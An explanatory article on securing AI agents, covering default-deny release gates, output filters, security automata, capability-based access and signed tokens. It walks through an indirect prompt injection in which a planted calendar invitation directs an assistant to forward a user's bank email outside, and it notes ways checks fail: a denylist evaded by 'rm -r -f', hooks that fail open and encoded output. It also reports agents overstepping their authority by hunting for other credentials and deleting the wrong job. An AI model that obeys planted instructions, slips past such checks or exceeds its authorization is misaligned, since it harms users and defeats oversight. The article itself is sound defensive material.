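# Default-deny release and output filtering for AI agents

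## How an AI agent acts and where its actions can be checked

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop, choosing an action, reading the result and choosing again until it has finished the task. Agents send mail, run commands, transfer money and delete files, often with nobody watching each step. Unlike a chatbot's wrong answer, an agent's wrong action changes something outside the conversation, and sometimes the change can't be undone.

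Developers have two broad ways of keeping an agent's actions safe. One holds every action back until a separate component releases it. The other lets the agent act freely and relies on a filter to catch harmful actions. Both put a check between the model and the world, and real products mix them. If the check breaks, work stops in the first design, while in the second harmful actions run, possibly for a long time before anyone notices.

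### The agent loop

A language model on its own only produces text. To act, it needs an ordinary program around it, which developers often call the harness, to turn some of that text into deeds. The developer gives the model a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the arguments it takes. The division of labor in Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers, is strict: "The model never runs anything on its own." A request goes through these steps:

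1. The harness sends the model the user's request and the list of tools.
2. The model returns either a final message or a tool call, which is a structured request to run a named function with given arguments.
3. The harness takes the name and arguments out of the tool call and runs the function.
4. The harness adds the result to the conversation and sends all of it back to the model.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the model returns a message with no tool call in it.

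Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the same cycle in OpenAI's coding agent Codex and says that one request can lead to hundreds of tool calls. Bolin also points out that the agent's output includes more than its closing message. A coding agent's main output is usually the code it has changed on the user's machine, and a closing message such as "I added the file" arrives after the file exists.

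An AI office assistant might have tools for mail, calendar, web and payments. Suppose its user asks what Thursday's supplier event is about. The model returns one call to the calendar tool. The harness fetches the event and passes the description back to the model, which writes a short summary in one message.

Now suppose that somebody outside the company sent the invitation. Its description ends with instructions for any assistant reading the event to forward the latest message from the user's bank to an outside address before writing the summary. In step 4, those instructions enter the same conversation as the user's question. If the model follows them, it next outputs a call that searches the mailbox and a call that sends a message. The harness is working correctly, and both calls are well formed and use tools that the user gave the assistant. The assistant then returns an accurate summary,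 so the user has no reason to look further.

### Where harmful actions come from

*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced this attack as indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in content the agent will read to redirect what it does. Earlier work had mostly assumed that the attacker was the person typing to the model. Greshake and colleagues showed that the attacker needs no access to the conversation, and they demonstrated working attacks on Bing's GPT-4 chat, code-completion engines and their own test applications.

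An attacker can deliver instructions to a model by very simple means. Text hidden from human readers on a web page affected Bing's chat when it read the page. An attacker can also email the instructions to the victim, hide them in an image, or plant one short line that makes the model fetch a longer set. Greshake and colleagues described an email assistant that reads a poisoned message, looks up personal data and emails it out. They noted that such an assistant could also send the poisoned text to other people, which would make the prompt a computer worm.

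According to *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (Bhattarai and Vu, 2026), the model doesn't treat the calendar entry as just data because of how models take in text. The user's question and the event description reach the model as one sequence of tokens (the units of text it processes), and the model runs the same computation over all of them. A developer can mark which part came from whom, but the marks are text too, and an attacker can imitate them. Databases once had a similar weakness, SQL injection, in which a value typed into a form could run as a command. The fix was to send commands and values through separate channels.

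Training can make a model less susceptible to prompt injection. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (January 2025) reports how Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, handled 31 injection scenarios. The model was susceptible in 62% of them without any mitigation and in 23% after OpenAI's work on it. OpenAI built the set from situations that had fooled older versions, so the 23% doesn't estimate how often attacks succeed in ordinary use. But training still left this model susceptible to some attacks, and something outside the model had to guard against those.

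Bhattarai and Vu single out one combination of conditions as dangerous: the agent reads untrusted content, has access to private data, and can act on the outside world. The office assistant meets all three with only a calendar and a mailbox. Researchers study similar agents in *AgentDojo* (2024), a test environment with 97 realistic tasks and 629 security test cases, including email, banking and travel booking. *StepGuard* (2026) tests a model trained to check agents step by step, placing it in that environment just before each tool runs. It measures both the share of attacks that succeed and how much ordinary work still gets done.

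Harmful actions can originate with the user or the model as well as with an outside attacker. OpenAI sorted the risks of Operator by who is at fault and included all three. A user may ask for something harmful on purpose, such as fraud, or out of carelessness. For example, the office assistant's user could tell it to mail a customer list to a competitor.

The model can also make mistakes. OpenAI ran Operator without safeguards on 100 prompts resembling everyday tasks and found 13 errors that caused some nuisance. A user could undo eight of them within minutes. The other five were harder to reverse or potentially serious, including an email to the wrong recipient and a medication reminder with the wrong date.

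A model that understands the user's goal can still fail by taking an overeager action, one that serves the goal but exceeds what the user authorized. The incident log behind Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering article about the company's coding agent, includes several examples. In one, an agent hit a login error and started searching configuration files for other credentials it could use. In another, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. The office assistant would be overeager if it read that Thursday's event has a registration fee and paid it. No attacker would be involved, and the user might welcome the payment, but the user asked only for a summary.

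Anthropic lists one more cause, a model that pursues a goal of its own, and observes that the defense is to block the action whatever the cause. That is mostly right, and it makes the check easier to build, because a message to an outside address looks the same whether an attacker, a confused model or an overeager one produced it. A malicious user is harder to defend against, because the person who gives permission is also the source of the harm. A check that tests only whether the user authorized the action will let it through.

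### Four places to put a check

A check between steps 3 and 4 can examine a tool's result before the model reads it. Anthropic does this in Claude Code with a probe that scans files, web pages and command output. If the content looks like an attempt to hijack the agent, the probe adds a warning to what the model reads. In the calendar example, this check would examine the planted lines before they could affect the model. It would not prevent the registration fee payment, because no hostile text led to it.

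A check between steps 2 and 3 can inspect the tool call before the harness runs it. At this point the action is fully specified but has not happened, whatever its source. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, a guide for developers, describes a procedure for this point. Instead of executing the tool, the run records a request for approval and returns its saved state. The application approves or rejects the request, and the run resumes where it stopped. The application can store that state, so the decision may come much later without the agent having to start again.

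Developers cannot always check a tool call before it runs. Some tools, such as web search, run on the model provider's servers. Anthropic notes that such a tool has usually already run by the time the developer's program sees the call. This matters even for tools that seem only to read, because a web request can send private data out in the address it fetches.

The third place to check is the final message. This makes sense for a chatbot, which produces nothing else, but it does little to protect the office assistant against the planted instruction. The summary is accurate, so it passes the check, and by then the assistant has already sent out the bank's message. Checking the user's original request, which OpenAI also offers, would be no more effective here, because the request was innocent.

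Finally, a person can check an action after it has taken effect. Claude Code has a mode in which the agent edits files without asking and the developer reviews the changes afterward. This is reasonable for files under version control, where edits can be undone, and it would also have suited eight of Operator's 13 errors. It would not suit sent emails or most payments.

When several agents work in a chain, OpenAI's toolkit runs input checks only for the first agent and output checks only for the agent that writes the final answer. An agent in the middle could send an email without going through either check. OpenAI therefore advises developers to put the check next to the tool that performs the action.

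### Two architectures and two questions

The first architecture is default-deny release, in which a release component separate from the agent must approve each action before it runs. The action does not run if no rule matches, no verdict arrives or the checker fails. Bhattarai and Vu divide the process into three phases: the model proposes an action, a checker outside the model decides whether to allow it, and a trusted program executes the allowed action. A proposal has no effect by itself, even if an attacker controls what the model proposes.

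The second architecture is the output filter, a checker that lets the agent's output through unless it detects something bad. Output here includes tool calls as well as messages. A filter can sit at the same point in the loop as a release component, so position doesn't distinguish the two.

Checks on an agent's actions differ in what happens to the action if the checker returns nothing, and in whether the checker looks for permission or for signs of harm.

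| Check | If the checker returns nothing | What it looks for |
|---|---|---|
| Allowlist | The action does not run | Permission |
| Denylist | The action runs | Signs of harm |
| Classifier that must answer before each call | The action does not run | Mostly signs of harm |
| Log review afterward | The action has already run | Usually signs of harm |

An allowlist names the actions that may run and stops everything else. Claude Code has a mode that comes close to a pure allowlist, which Anthropic recommends for restricted environments. It runs calls that match the user's allow rules, along with a few harmless kinds such as reading files in the project, and blocks calls that would normally prompt the user for approval. If the office assistant's allowlist held only "read a calendar event", the forwarding call would be blocked because it matched nothing on the list, even if nobody recognized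 it as an attack.

A denylist allows everything except what it lists. Anthropic gives the example of a script that blocks any command containing "rm -rf", which deletes a folder and everything in it. The script doesn't block "rm -r -f", which does the same thing. In Claude Code, other permission rules still apply to a command the script has passed, but a denylist alone would let it run. Similarly, if the office assistant had a rule against mailing known bad addresses, an attacker would only need a new address to get around it.

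The classifier is the check people are most likely to miscategorize. In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model reviews actions before they run, except those that rules or built-in exemptions settle first. If the review produces no verdict, for instance because it times out, Claude Code denies the action, so by the first question the classifier is a gate. But it works largely from a list of dangers, including mass deletion of cloud storage, production deployments and sending sensitive data to outside destinations. It also considers permission, and its instructions treat anything the agent chose on its own as unauthorized until the user says otherwise. In the procedure Anthropic describes, however, the classifier applies the block rules first, then the exceptions to them, and only then considers the user's intent. It therefore judges actions much as a filter does, even though a failed review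 leads to denial, and it may well approve a harmful action that doesn't look dangerous.

Log review cannot stop an action because it happens afterward. A reviewer could compare the log with a list of authorized actions to see whether the bank's message was permitted, but the message would already have been sent. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 paper on shared computers, Saltzer and Schroeder called this approach "compromise recording" and compared it to an unbreakable padlock on a flimsy file cabinet. A thief can take the papers only by breaking the cabinet, so the owner finds out. They added that computer systems rarely used this approach because a clever attacker can undo both the damage and the record of it.

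The first question also applies to broken checkers, which often behave differently from their design. Claude Code lets users attach hooks, small checks of their own that run before each tool call. A hook that finishes normally without printing anything does not approve the call, which goes on to the usual permission rules. But if a hook depends on an external tool server that is not connected, the program records an error and execution continues. In a 2025 version of the documentation, Anthropic specified that a hook script blocks the action by exiting with code 2, and that execution continues after other error codes. An ordinary crash in such a script would therefore skip the check, even if the script contained a flawless allowlist. Anthropic tells users to enforce firm rules through the permission system instead of hooks, and OpenAI advises that sensitive security work "fail closed" when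 a review times out or becomes unavailable.

### The principles behind default-deny

Both questions are much older than language models. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote about how to keep people who shared one large computer out of files they had no right to see. They observed that preventing all unauthorized use is a negative requirement, which is very hard to prove because you would have to show that you had thought of every threat. They offered eight design principles instead, three of which apply directly to agents.

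The second question rests on the principle of fail-safe defaults: "Base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion." Following it makes mistakes easier to notice. If someone forgets an entry in a list of permissions, the person refused access will complain, so the error comes to light quickly. A forgotten prohibition leaves a hole that normal use may never reveal.

The first half of that argument, that people notice wrong refusals, is a little weaker for agents than it was in 1975. When Claude Code's classifier blocks an action, the program returns the refusal to the model with an instruction to find a safer way, and it involves a person only after three blocks in a row or 20 in total. A wrong refusal may therefore cause some detours without anyone hearing of it. The second half, that wrongly allowed actions can go unnoticed, still holds. The user who receives an accurate summary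 of Thursday's event doesn't know that a message was also sent.

Complete mediation requires a check on every access to every object, which is hard to achieve in practice. Bolin mentions that the Codex sandbox, which limits what commands can access, covers only the shell tool that Codex provides. Tools from outside servers have to enforce their own limits. In one Claude Code setting, the model writes a program that makes tool calls, and the classifier reviews the program once but not the calls inside it. Saltzer and Schroeder offered their principles as warnings, not absolute rules, so neither arrangement is necessarily wrong, but anyone evaluating these checks should find out what can get past them.

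Least privilege means that every program runs with only the rights its job requires. Summarizing the event requires the right to read one calendar entry. The office assistant can also search the mailbox, send messages and spend money, and the planted instruction is dangerous only because of these extra rights. If the assistant had held only the right to read that entry, the model might still have followed the attacker's instruction, but the resulting calls would have failed for lack of rights. Saltzer and Schroeder's paper already describes capabilities, which can grant rights this narrowly. A capability is an unforgeable token that names a resource and carries the right to use it.

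## Deciding what the check must guarantee

Before writing rules for the office assistant, a developer has to decide what the check should guarantee. While the assistant runs, a check can enforce the rule "The assistant never emails anyone outside the company" by refusing to send those emails. It can't guarantee that "the assistant always answers the customer in the end," because refusing an action doesn't make the model come up with a good one. In the early 2000s, computer scientists worked out much of the boundary between what such checks can and can't enforce. Their results apply fairly directly to language models because they don't depend on how the monitored program chooses its actions.

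### Monitors that can only stop the agent

Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) studies monitors that follow a program step by step and terminate it when the next step would break a rule. Such a monitor has information about what the program has done so far, but not about what the program will do later or would have done with different inputs. Firewalls and release components work this way.

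A policy, for Schneider, is any test on the whole set of runs that a program could produce. A monitor of this kind can enforce a policy only if three conditions hold:

1. The policy judges each run on its own, without comparing it to other possible runs.
2. Once a partial run breaks the policy, no continuation can repair it.
3. Every run that breaks the policy does so after a finite number of steps.

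Policies that meet these conditions are safety properties, which are, informally, rules that some bad thing must never happen. Formally, if a run σ violates a safety property P, then σ has a finite beginning τ such that every run starting with τ also violates P. The monitor has to act at τ, because the program might stop there with the violation uncorrected.

Rules about who may use which resource are safety properties, but a rule that something good must eventually happen is not, because an unfinished run might still satisfy it, so a monitor can never declare a violation. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a security agent that must resolve or escalate an incident ticket before it finishes. A developer can approximate this rule with a safety property by refusing the agent's final message while the ticket is open, but the ticket will stay open if the agent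 crashes or gets stuck in a loop.

Preventing leaks is also outside the class. Whether an output reveals a secret depends partly on what the program would have output if the secret had been different, and a single run doesn't contain that information.

Some safety properties are unenforceable too. "No request waits longer than 60 seconds" is violated at a definite moment, but a monitor can't stop time from passing. Basin and colleagues (2012) refined Schneider's account by separating actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. A web search that runs on the model provider's servers is an action that a developer's monitor can only observe.

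### A security automaton for the office assistant

Schneider described enforceable policies as security automata. An automaton has a set of states, a starting state and a rule that gives the next state for each action. If the rule gives no next state, the action doesn't run. One of Schneider's examples forbids sending messages after reading a file. Adapted to the office assistant, the policy is "no outward message after reading a secret", and it needs only two states, "clean" and "exposed":

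| State | Next tool call | Decision | New state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Reads no secret | Run | Clean |
| Clean | Reads a secret | Run | Exposed |
| Exposed | Anything except an outward message | Run | Exposed |
| Exposed | Outward message | Stop | None |

Suppose the developer counts all mail as secret. In the calendar attack, the assistant first reads Thursday's event, and the automaton stays in the clean state. The planted instructions then lead the model to search the mailbox for the bank's message, which moves the automaton to the exposed state. The next call would send that message to an outside address, and the automaton has no transition for it. The monitor never has to recognize the instructions as an attack. It also doesn't have to end the session, so the assistant could still write its summary. Schneider found that reporting a violation to the program and letting it try another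 step doesn't change which policies a monitor can enforce.

The rule is stricter than its purpose requires. If the user asks the assistant to read the bank's message and reply to the bank, the automaton blocks the reply, even if it is only "thank you". Halting monitors in general can't enforce "no secret gets out" exactly, so they enforce a stronger rule that implies it.

The rule also depends on how it defines "reads a secret" and "outward message". Schneider warned that a program may have many ways to send messages, some of them well hidden, and that the definition must include them all. For the assistant, these would include a web request with data in the address and a calendar invitation to an outside guest. A "forward" tool that reads a message and sends it in one call is a subtler problem, because the table above would allow that call in the clean state. The developer would have to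 split the tool in two or forbid the combined call.

Finally, every call has to pass through the automaton, and the agent must not be able to change the automaton's state. The state also has to last as long as the secret does. Otherwise, the assistant could save the bank's message in a notes file, start a new session in the clean state, and send the notes.

### Changing actions instead of stopping them

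Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003), in *Edit Automata*, analyzed monitors that can not only refuse an action but also suppress it while the program continues, or insert actions of their own. They required an edit automaton, which can do both, to be sound, meaning that everything it lets out obeys the policy, and transparent, meaning that it preserves the meaning of runs that already obeyed. Without transparency, a monitor could enforce any rule by blocking every action.

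Their example is a market where anyone who takes apples must pay for them. If the customer takes the apples first, a monitor that can only halt the program must either risk theft or block an honest purchase. An edit automaton holds back the taking until the customer pays, then releases both actions together. It can enforce any property of terminating runs this way, suppressing every action until the sequence so far is legal. For programs that may run forever, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005), in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, showed that edit automata can enforce every reasonable safety property and some non-safety properties.

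The trick works only if the program continues as though its action has happened. Ligatti and colleagues give email as a case where this fails: a monitor can't simulate sending a message, wait for the reply and then undo the sending. They also showed that even edit automata enforce only safety properties if each action must go through before the monitor processes the next one and the program may attempt any sequence of actions. They recommended this stricter standard for interactive programs that need a result from each action before continuing. An agent is such a program, since the harness returns the result of each call before the model makes the next one.

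So the extra powers help an agent mainly where the monitor can return a truthful placeholder. For example, a mail tool could return "queued" and hold all messages until the session ends. A web search has no such placeholder, because the agent needs the actual results.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) compares two positions for a similar monitor, called a shield, in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and reward. A preemptive shield gives the program a list of safe actions to choose from. A post-posed shield lets the program choose freely and replaces the choice only if it is unsafe.

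Both kinds of shield release an action only if the system can stay safe afterward whatever happens next, which requires planning ahead. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a 100-liter water tank whose valve lets in up to 2 liters a second and, once switched, must keep its setting for at least three seconds. The shield refuses to open the valve once the tank holds more than 93 liters. To find that threshold, they combined the safety rules with a rough model of the tank into a game against the environment, then computed the states from which the shield can always win.

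For the office assistant, a preemptive shield would remove the mail tool from the model's list once the model has read a secret, while a post-posed shield would intercept the call. Interception works better for free-form arguments, since nobody can list every acceptable email in advance. But replacing a bad action is harder with an email than with a valve, which has only two settings, because it isn't obvious which email a shield should send in place of one to the wrong person. The shield's guarantee also holds only while the environment behaves as the developer's description says it will, and a developer can write such a description for a water tank but hardly for the open web.

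### Why no checker is exact

All of this assumes that the monitor can tell whether the next action is bad. It can easily check whether a message is going to an address outside the company, but no monitor can tell in general whether a program is harmful. This follows from Rice's theorem in computability theory, which states that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether its behavior has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) applies the theorem to filters on language models, which can write programs.

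Suppose the assistant proposes a script that runs a long calculation and mails out the customer list if the calculation finishes. To decide whether the script leaks the list, the checker would need to know whether the calculation finishes, and no algorithm can determine that for all calculations. This result doesn't strictly apply to real computers, which have finite memory, as Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge. They argue that the problem remains hard in practice, citing the difficulty it still causes in malware detection.

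Any checker will therefore misjudge some scripts or fail to reach a verdict on them, and the two architectures differ in which mistakes they allow. A conservative gate refuses any script it can't show to be safe, including harmless ones, while a permissive filter runs any script it can't show to be harmful, including some that are. Rice's theorem still allows proofs that particular programs are safe. Schneider describes proof-carrying code, in which a program comes with a proof that a machine can check before running it. A gate that required such proofs would release no program that violated the stated policy, as long as the proof checker was correct, but it would also reject every harmless program that came without a proof.

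### Do the limits on filters apply to tool calls?

Glukhov and colleagues give another argument, which holds even for short outputs and finite memory. Suppose a model can apply any reversible encoding that its user describes, and the filter has no information about which encodings the user can undo. For any innocent-looking output, some encoding turns a harmful text into that output. If an encoded text is as harmful as the original, the filter must either forbid or allow everything.

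The theorem covers even a codebook made up to fit one particular output, an assumption that greatly favors the attacker. Glukhov and colleagues concede that real attackers rarely know which outputs will pass and would have to use a general method such as encryption. They also concede that models make mistakes when following instructions to use such a method, although a model with a code interpreter can avoid many of these mistakes.

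Whether the argument applies to tool calls depends on what reads the call's parameters. A payment system takes an account number literally, so an encrypted number won't send money to the attacker. But an attacker who receives an email can decode its body. A filter that scans outgoing mail for the text of the bank's message would miss an encrypted copy, whereas a check on the recipient would stop both the plain and encrypted versions. Scripts are the worst case because a script can decode its own contents when it runs.

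*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) reaches a similar worst-case conclusion. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, filtering either prompts or outputs for harmful content can be computationally intractable for a filter that has no access to the model's internals. The same limit would apply to a release component that tried to judge whether a message was harmful, but not to one that only looks up the recipient in a list, which requires no such judgment.

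Bhattarai and Vu claim that an attacker can fool any learned filter that reads the same mixture of trusted and untrusted text as the agent's model. They state only that this happens "with non-zero probability", which could be very small. Their theorem rules out a guarantee, but developers can't use it to estimate how many attacks would succeed.

Glukhov and colleagues describe a solution, which is to allow only outputs that somebody has approved in advance. They note that this makes a model much less useful. The restriction would severely limit a chatbot but would take little away from an agent that needs one calendar call to do its job.

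### When permitted steps add up to a forbidden result

Even approved outputs can be dangerous in combination. Glukhov and colleagues describe a user who asks for individually harmless parts of a ransomware program in separate conversations and then assembles them. Agents can likewise cause harm by combining actions that are each harmless.

*Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) gives a two-step example. While diagnosing a fault, an agent is allowed to change which version of a program is installed and where user traffic goes, but it must not expose users to unreviewed code. The agent installs a new version and then directs live traffic to it. Each step is allowed, but if the new version hasn't been reviewed, the two together break the rule. An allowlist without memory receives the same second call whether or not a review took place,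 so it must give the same answer in both cases. A check on the final state would detect the problem only after both changes had taken effect.

To restrict a pair of calls, the monitor needs memory of earlier calls, like the two-state automaton. Adding more checks on single calls won't help. Schneider showed that monitors running side by side enforce all of their rules at once, but rules that each cover a single call still don't restrict pairs. *ToolGuardian* (2026) describes a system that can block a network call after a read of sensitive data, even if each is permitted separately. According to *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, such history-based checks work only when the monitor observes all the calls involved.

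*Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) measured how much it helps for a guard to remember earlier disclosures. A calendar agent running on the model Qwen3-30B was given a task in which individually permitted disclosures could add up to more than the user had agreed to share. Without a guard, the agent overstepped in 22 of 60 runs. A guard that compared each action with the declared purpose barely helped, and the agent still overstepped in 20 of 60. A guard that tracked the total disclosed prevented every overstep and blocked none of 120 harmless runs. A second model, Gemma-4, never overstepped, so the value of a guard depends on the agent.

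Even a monitor with perfect memory cannot enforce some policies. Pandey and colleagues imagine a scheduling assistant that may reveal when its user is free, but not why the user is busy. In one situation, a busy slot is an ordinary meeting, and the assistant offers slot 10. In another, the free times are the same but the busy slot is a confidential job interview, and the assistant offers slot 11. Either offer alone is acceptable, but together they show that the hidden reason influenced the offer, which the policy forbids.

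A monitor that is limited to one run at a time and never raises a false alarm provably detects no violations of this kind. Any single run could have come from an assistant that obeys the policy, so flagging it would risk a false alarm, and the monitor has to let every run pass. Schneider had already identified this leak problem as one that halting monitors cannot solve.

Pandey and colleagues also asked nine language models to judge such cases step by step. Eight never blocked anything in 30 trials each, and the ninth blocked about as rarely as it did in a harmless comparison. When the same models were shown both runs together, eight detected the problem every time and the other detected it in 17 of 30 trials. A developer who needs this guarantee can compare runs, audit the agent offline, or accept false alarms. The developer can also have the offer written using only the free times, so that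 the reasons can't influence it. It is less clear how much the gap matters in practice, because the scenarios were artificial and Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaked nothing in an 80-run audit.

### The argument for default-deny

The case for default-deny depends on three premises: nobody can list every harmful action, somebody can list the actions a task needs, and the agent cannot influence the gate that enforces the list. Bhattarai and Vu state the conclusion as a theorem. If every call passes through a correctly built gate that follows fixed rules and contains no language model, then nothing the model outputs can cause an action that the rules deny. This follows almost directly from the definitions, so the disagreement is about the premises.

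Rice's theorem and the encoding argument both support the claim that harmful actions can't be listed. But a filter may not need a complete list, because a trained classifier can recognize attacks it has never encountered. The impossibility results don't establish how often it will fail, so that has to be measured. This is a good argument for using a classifier when the danger is an honest mistake, such as a reminder with the wrong date, but a weaker one when the danger is an attacker, who can keep looking for cases the classifier gets wrong.

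The needed actions are easy to list for an assistant that summarizes a calendar event and much harder to list for a coding agent. A single entry such as "run a shell command" permits almost any program. Bhattarai and Vu's gate has a finite list of action types, but the arguments to those actions can still vary enormously. A model could write a new list for each task, but the agent's safety would then depend on that model's judgment. Even a perfect list would not stop a malicious user from misusing the actions on it.

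The premise about influence is the easiest to overestimate, because a gate can run on a separate machine and still depend on information from the agent. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes an attack much like the one on the office assistant, in which a calendar invitation leads to an email to an outside address. A guard next to the model can read the proposed call, but it can't determine that the arguments came from the invitation unless another component supplies that information. A wrapper around the mail tool can reliably restrict email to internal recipients, but it can't distinguish the attacker's email from one the user requested. Distinguishing them requires a guard in the program that coordinates the agent, with a record of where each piece of data came from. Even this guard doesn't help if a second agent reaches the mail tool by another route.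 Only a check at the mail service itself is certain to block that call.

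## Limiting what the agent can reach

A developer can also limit what the agent can reach. If the office assistant has no means of sending mail, the instruction planted in Thursday's invitation can't make it send any, and no checker has to judge the message. Operating-system designers have worked on this approach, called capability-based security, since Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn proposed it in 1966.

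### Names that carry their own permission

On most computers, a file's path identifies the file but doesn't grant access to it. Any program can write down "/etc/passwd", so when a program asks to open that file, the operating system has to check which user is running the program and whether that user may read the file. Rights that a program has only because of who runs it are called ambient authority. The program uses these rights without mentioning them, and often without its programmer having thought about them.

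A capability both identifies a resource and grants the right to use it. A Unix file descriptor is similar. When a program opens a file for reading, the system returns a small number that points to a table entry, which records which file it is and that the program may read it. The system keeps the table in its own memory, where the program can't alter it. Guessing other numbers gives the program no new access, because they lead only to things it already has open.

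In a pure capability system, a program can obtain a capability in only four ways:

1. **Initial conditions:** the program holds the capability when the system starts. The office assistant might start with the right to read Thursday's event.
2. **Parenthood:** a program that creates something receives the only capability to it. If the assistant creates a draft, it can edit the draft.
3. **Endowment:** a program that creates another program can give it some of its own capabilities at birth. The assistant could start a helper that holds the event and nothing else.
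4. **Introduction:** a program that holds capabilities to two others can send one of them a capability to the other. The assistant could later pass the helper a second event.

A program gains access only if something that already has it passes it on. A developer can therefore map which parts have what access at the start and work out the most that any part could ever reach, even if one part runs hostile code. If no chain of holders connects the assistant to the payment account, nothing the assistant reads can lead to a payment.

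A holder can also weaken a capability before passing it on. It creates an intermediary that forwards some requests and blocks the rest, then gives the recipient a capability for the intermediary instead of the original one. The intermediary might forward reads but not writes, or stop working at five o'clock. The holder can also revoke the access at any time by switching off the intermediary, without changing anything else.

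### The confused deputy

Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes an accident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users of a compiler there could choose which file it wrote debugging output to. The compiler also recorded usage statistics in a file in a system directory, SYSX, so Tymshare had given it the right to write to any file in that directory, including the company's billing records. One user named the billing file as the destination for debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had the right to write in SYSX, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

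The user had no such right, and the code that produced the debugging output was correct when its programmers wrote it. Hardy concluded that the problem arose because the compiler had authority from two sources, the user who ran it and its own license for SYSX. It needed to use the user's authority for the debugging file and its own for the statistics, but it had no way to specify to the operating system which one to use.

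Checking file names doesn't solve this. The compiler couldn't refuse every file in another directory, because users had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It couldn't refuse everything in SYSX either, because some users might have legitimate access. Refusing only the billing file would have left other sensitive files exposed. Tymshare then added a command that let a program choose between its two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two. The last time Hardy wrote down the conditions for opening a file, they contained 14 "and"s and "or"s.

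In a capability system, the compiler would start with a capability for the statistics file, and the user would pass it another for the debugging output. A user who may not write to the billing file could not give the compiler a capability for it, so the attack could not begin.

Most systems instead use access lists, which record who may use each resource. An access list showed that the compiler was allowed to write to the billing file, but it couldn't show on whose behalf the compiler was writing. Rajani, Garg and Rezk proved in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* that access control and object capabilities are fundamentally different, so a capability system is more than an access list stored in another place.

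### The mail tool as a deputy

Kashyap, Shivakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection*, compare prompt injection to Hardy's problem, and the office assistant fits the comparison closely. Its mail tool logs in with the user's account and can write to anyone. Whoever wrote the invitation has no rights to that account but names the bank's latest message and an outside address, and the model copies both names into its tool calls. The mail service then checks whether the user's account may send mail to that address and correctly finds that it may, just as Tymshare's operating system was correct about the compiler's permissions.

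A mail tool built on capabilities wouldn't accept an address as text. If the user asked for a reply to the supplier, the harness would create a capability to send one message in that conversation and give the assistant only that. An attacker could still plant an address, but the assistant couldn't send mail with an address alone.

This works less well for an agent than for a compiler, because the model chooses among the capabilities again at every step, after reading text from strangers. Tymshare's programmers could have fixed in code which capability the compiler used for which output. Suppose the assistant may read the whole mailbox and reply to the supplier, and the supplier planted the instruction. The model can then put the bank's message into its reply without exceeding either right. To prevent that, the harness must either avoid granting both rights for the same task or track what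 the assistant has read, as the two-state automaton did.

*PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks every tool call just before it runs. The system derives the agent's authority from the user's authenticated request, compares the call's effects with that authority, and tracks what content influenced the call. In tests on eight benchmarks with models from three families, it had the lowest or tied-lowest attack success rate in 76 of 79 comparisons with other defenses, and it reduced benign utility by at most three percentage points. These comparisons only rank the defenses, so they don't show how many attacks still succeeded. When Li and colleagues removed parts of the system one at a time, they found that the check on effects accounted for most of the gain in security.

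### Tokens that expire and shrink

An operating system can keep capabilities in a protected table, but a calendar service and a mail service on different computers have no shared table. They can use signed tokens instead. In *AGENTCAP* (2026), a token specifies an agent, an action, a resource and a session, along with an expiry time and a limit on the number of calls. It can also list calls that must be made first and combinations of calls that are forbidden. A policy engine signs the token, so any later change makes the signature invalid.

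A service can verify the token's signature without contacting the issuer, but the signature can't show whether the issuer has since revoked the token or the agent has used up its calls. A gateway therefore checks for revocation and remaining calls before each action. It also confirms that the agent presenting the token is the one named in the token, and that the call matches the action and resource stated there.

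An agent can delegate a token to another agent only in the same or a weaker form. If the original covers action a on resource r, with a budget of b calls, expiry time e and d further delegations allowed, the new token must satisfy

a′ = a, r′ = r, b′ ≤ b, e′ ≤ e, d′ < d.

Suppose the office assistant may read the calendar ten times before noon, with d = 2. It can give a helper three reads before eleven, with d = 1, and the helper can pass on one read with d = 0, which ends the chain. No agent in the chain can turn read access into write access. These conditions alone limit each new token separately, so the assistant could still give ten helpers ten reads each. If the total matters, the gateway has to count calls across all tokens with the same parent.

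Most services still issue coarser tokens than this. Many use OAuth, a standard that lets an application act for a user without learning the user's password. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) criticizes the standard for attaching permissions to an operator, such as "send mail", rather than to the whole operation that the user's task implies, such as "send this reply to the supplier". Finer permissions wouldn't fix this, because the details of an operation come from the task and sometimes from another server's answer.

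Narrow tokens are also inconvenient. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) gives the example of an agent that needs two read-only tools to summarize the open issues in one code repository. A token limited to reading that repository would have prevented the attack in the example. But the user's next task is to fix a failing build, which requires writing code, and the one after that may involve another repository, so people are tempted to issue one broad token and leave it in place.

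*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that agents make this compromise unnecessary. Companies assign rights to employees by role because nobody could reissue them for every task. An agent's task arrives as text, so a program can determine the necessary permissions when it assigns the task. Even a very capable agent can't misuse a credential that hasn't been issued.

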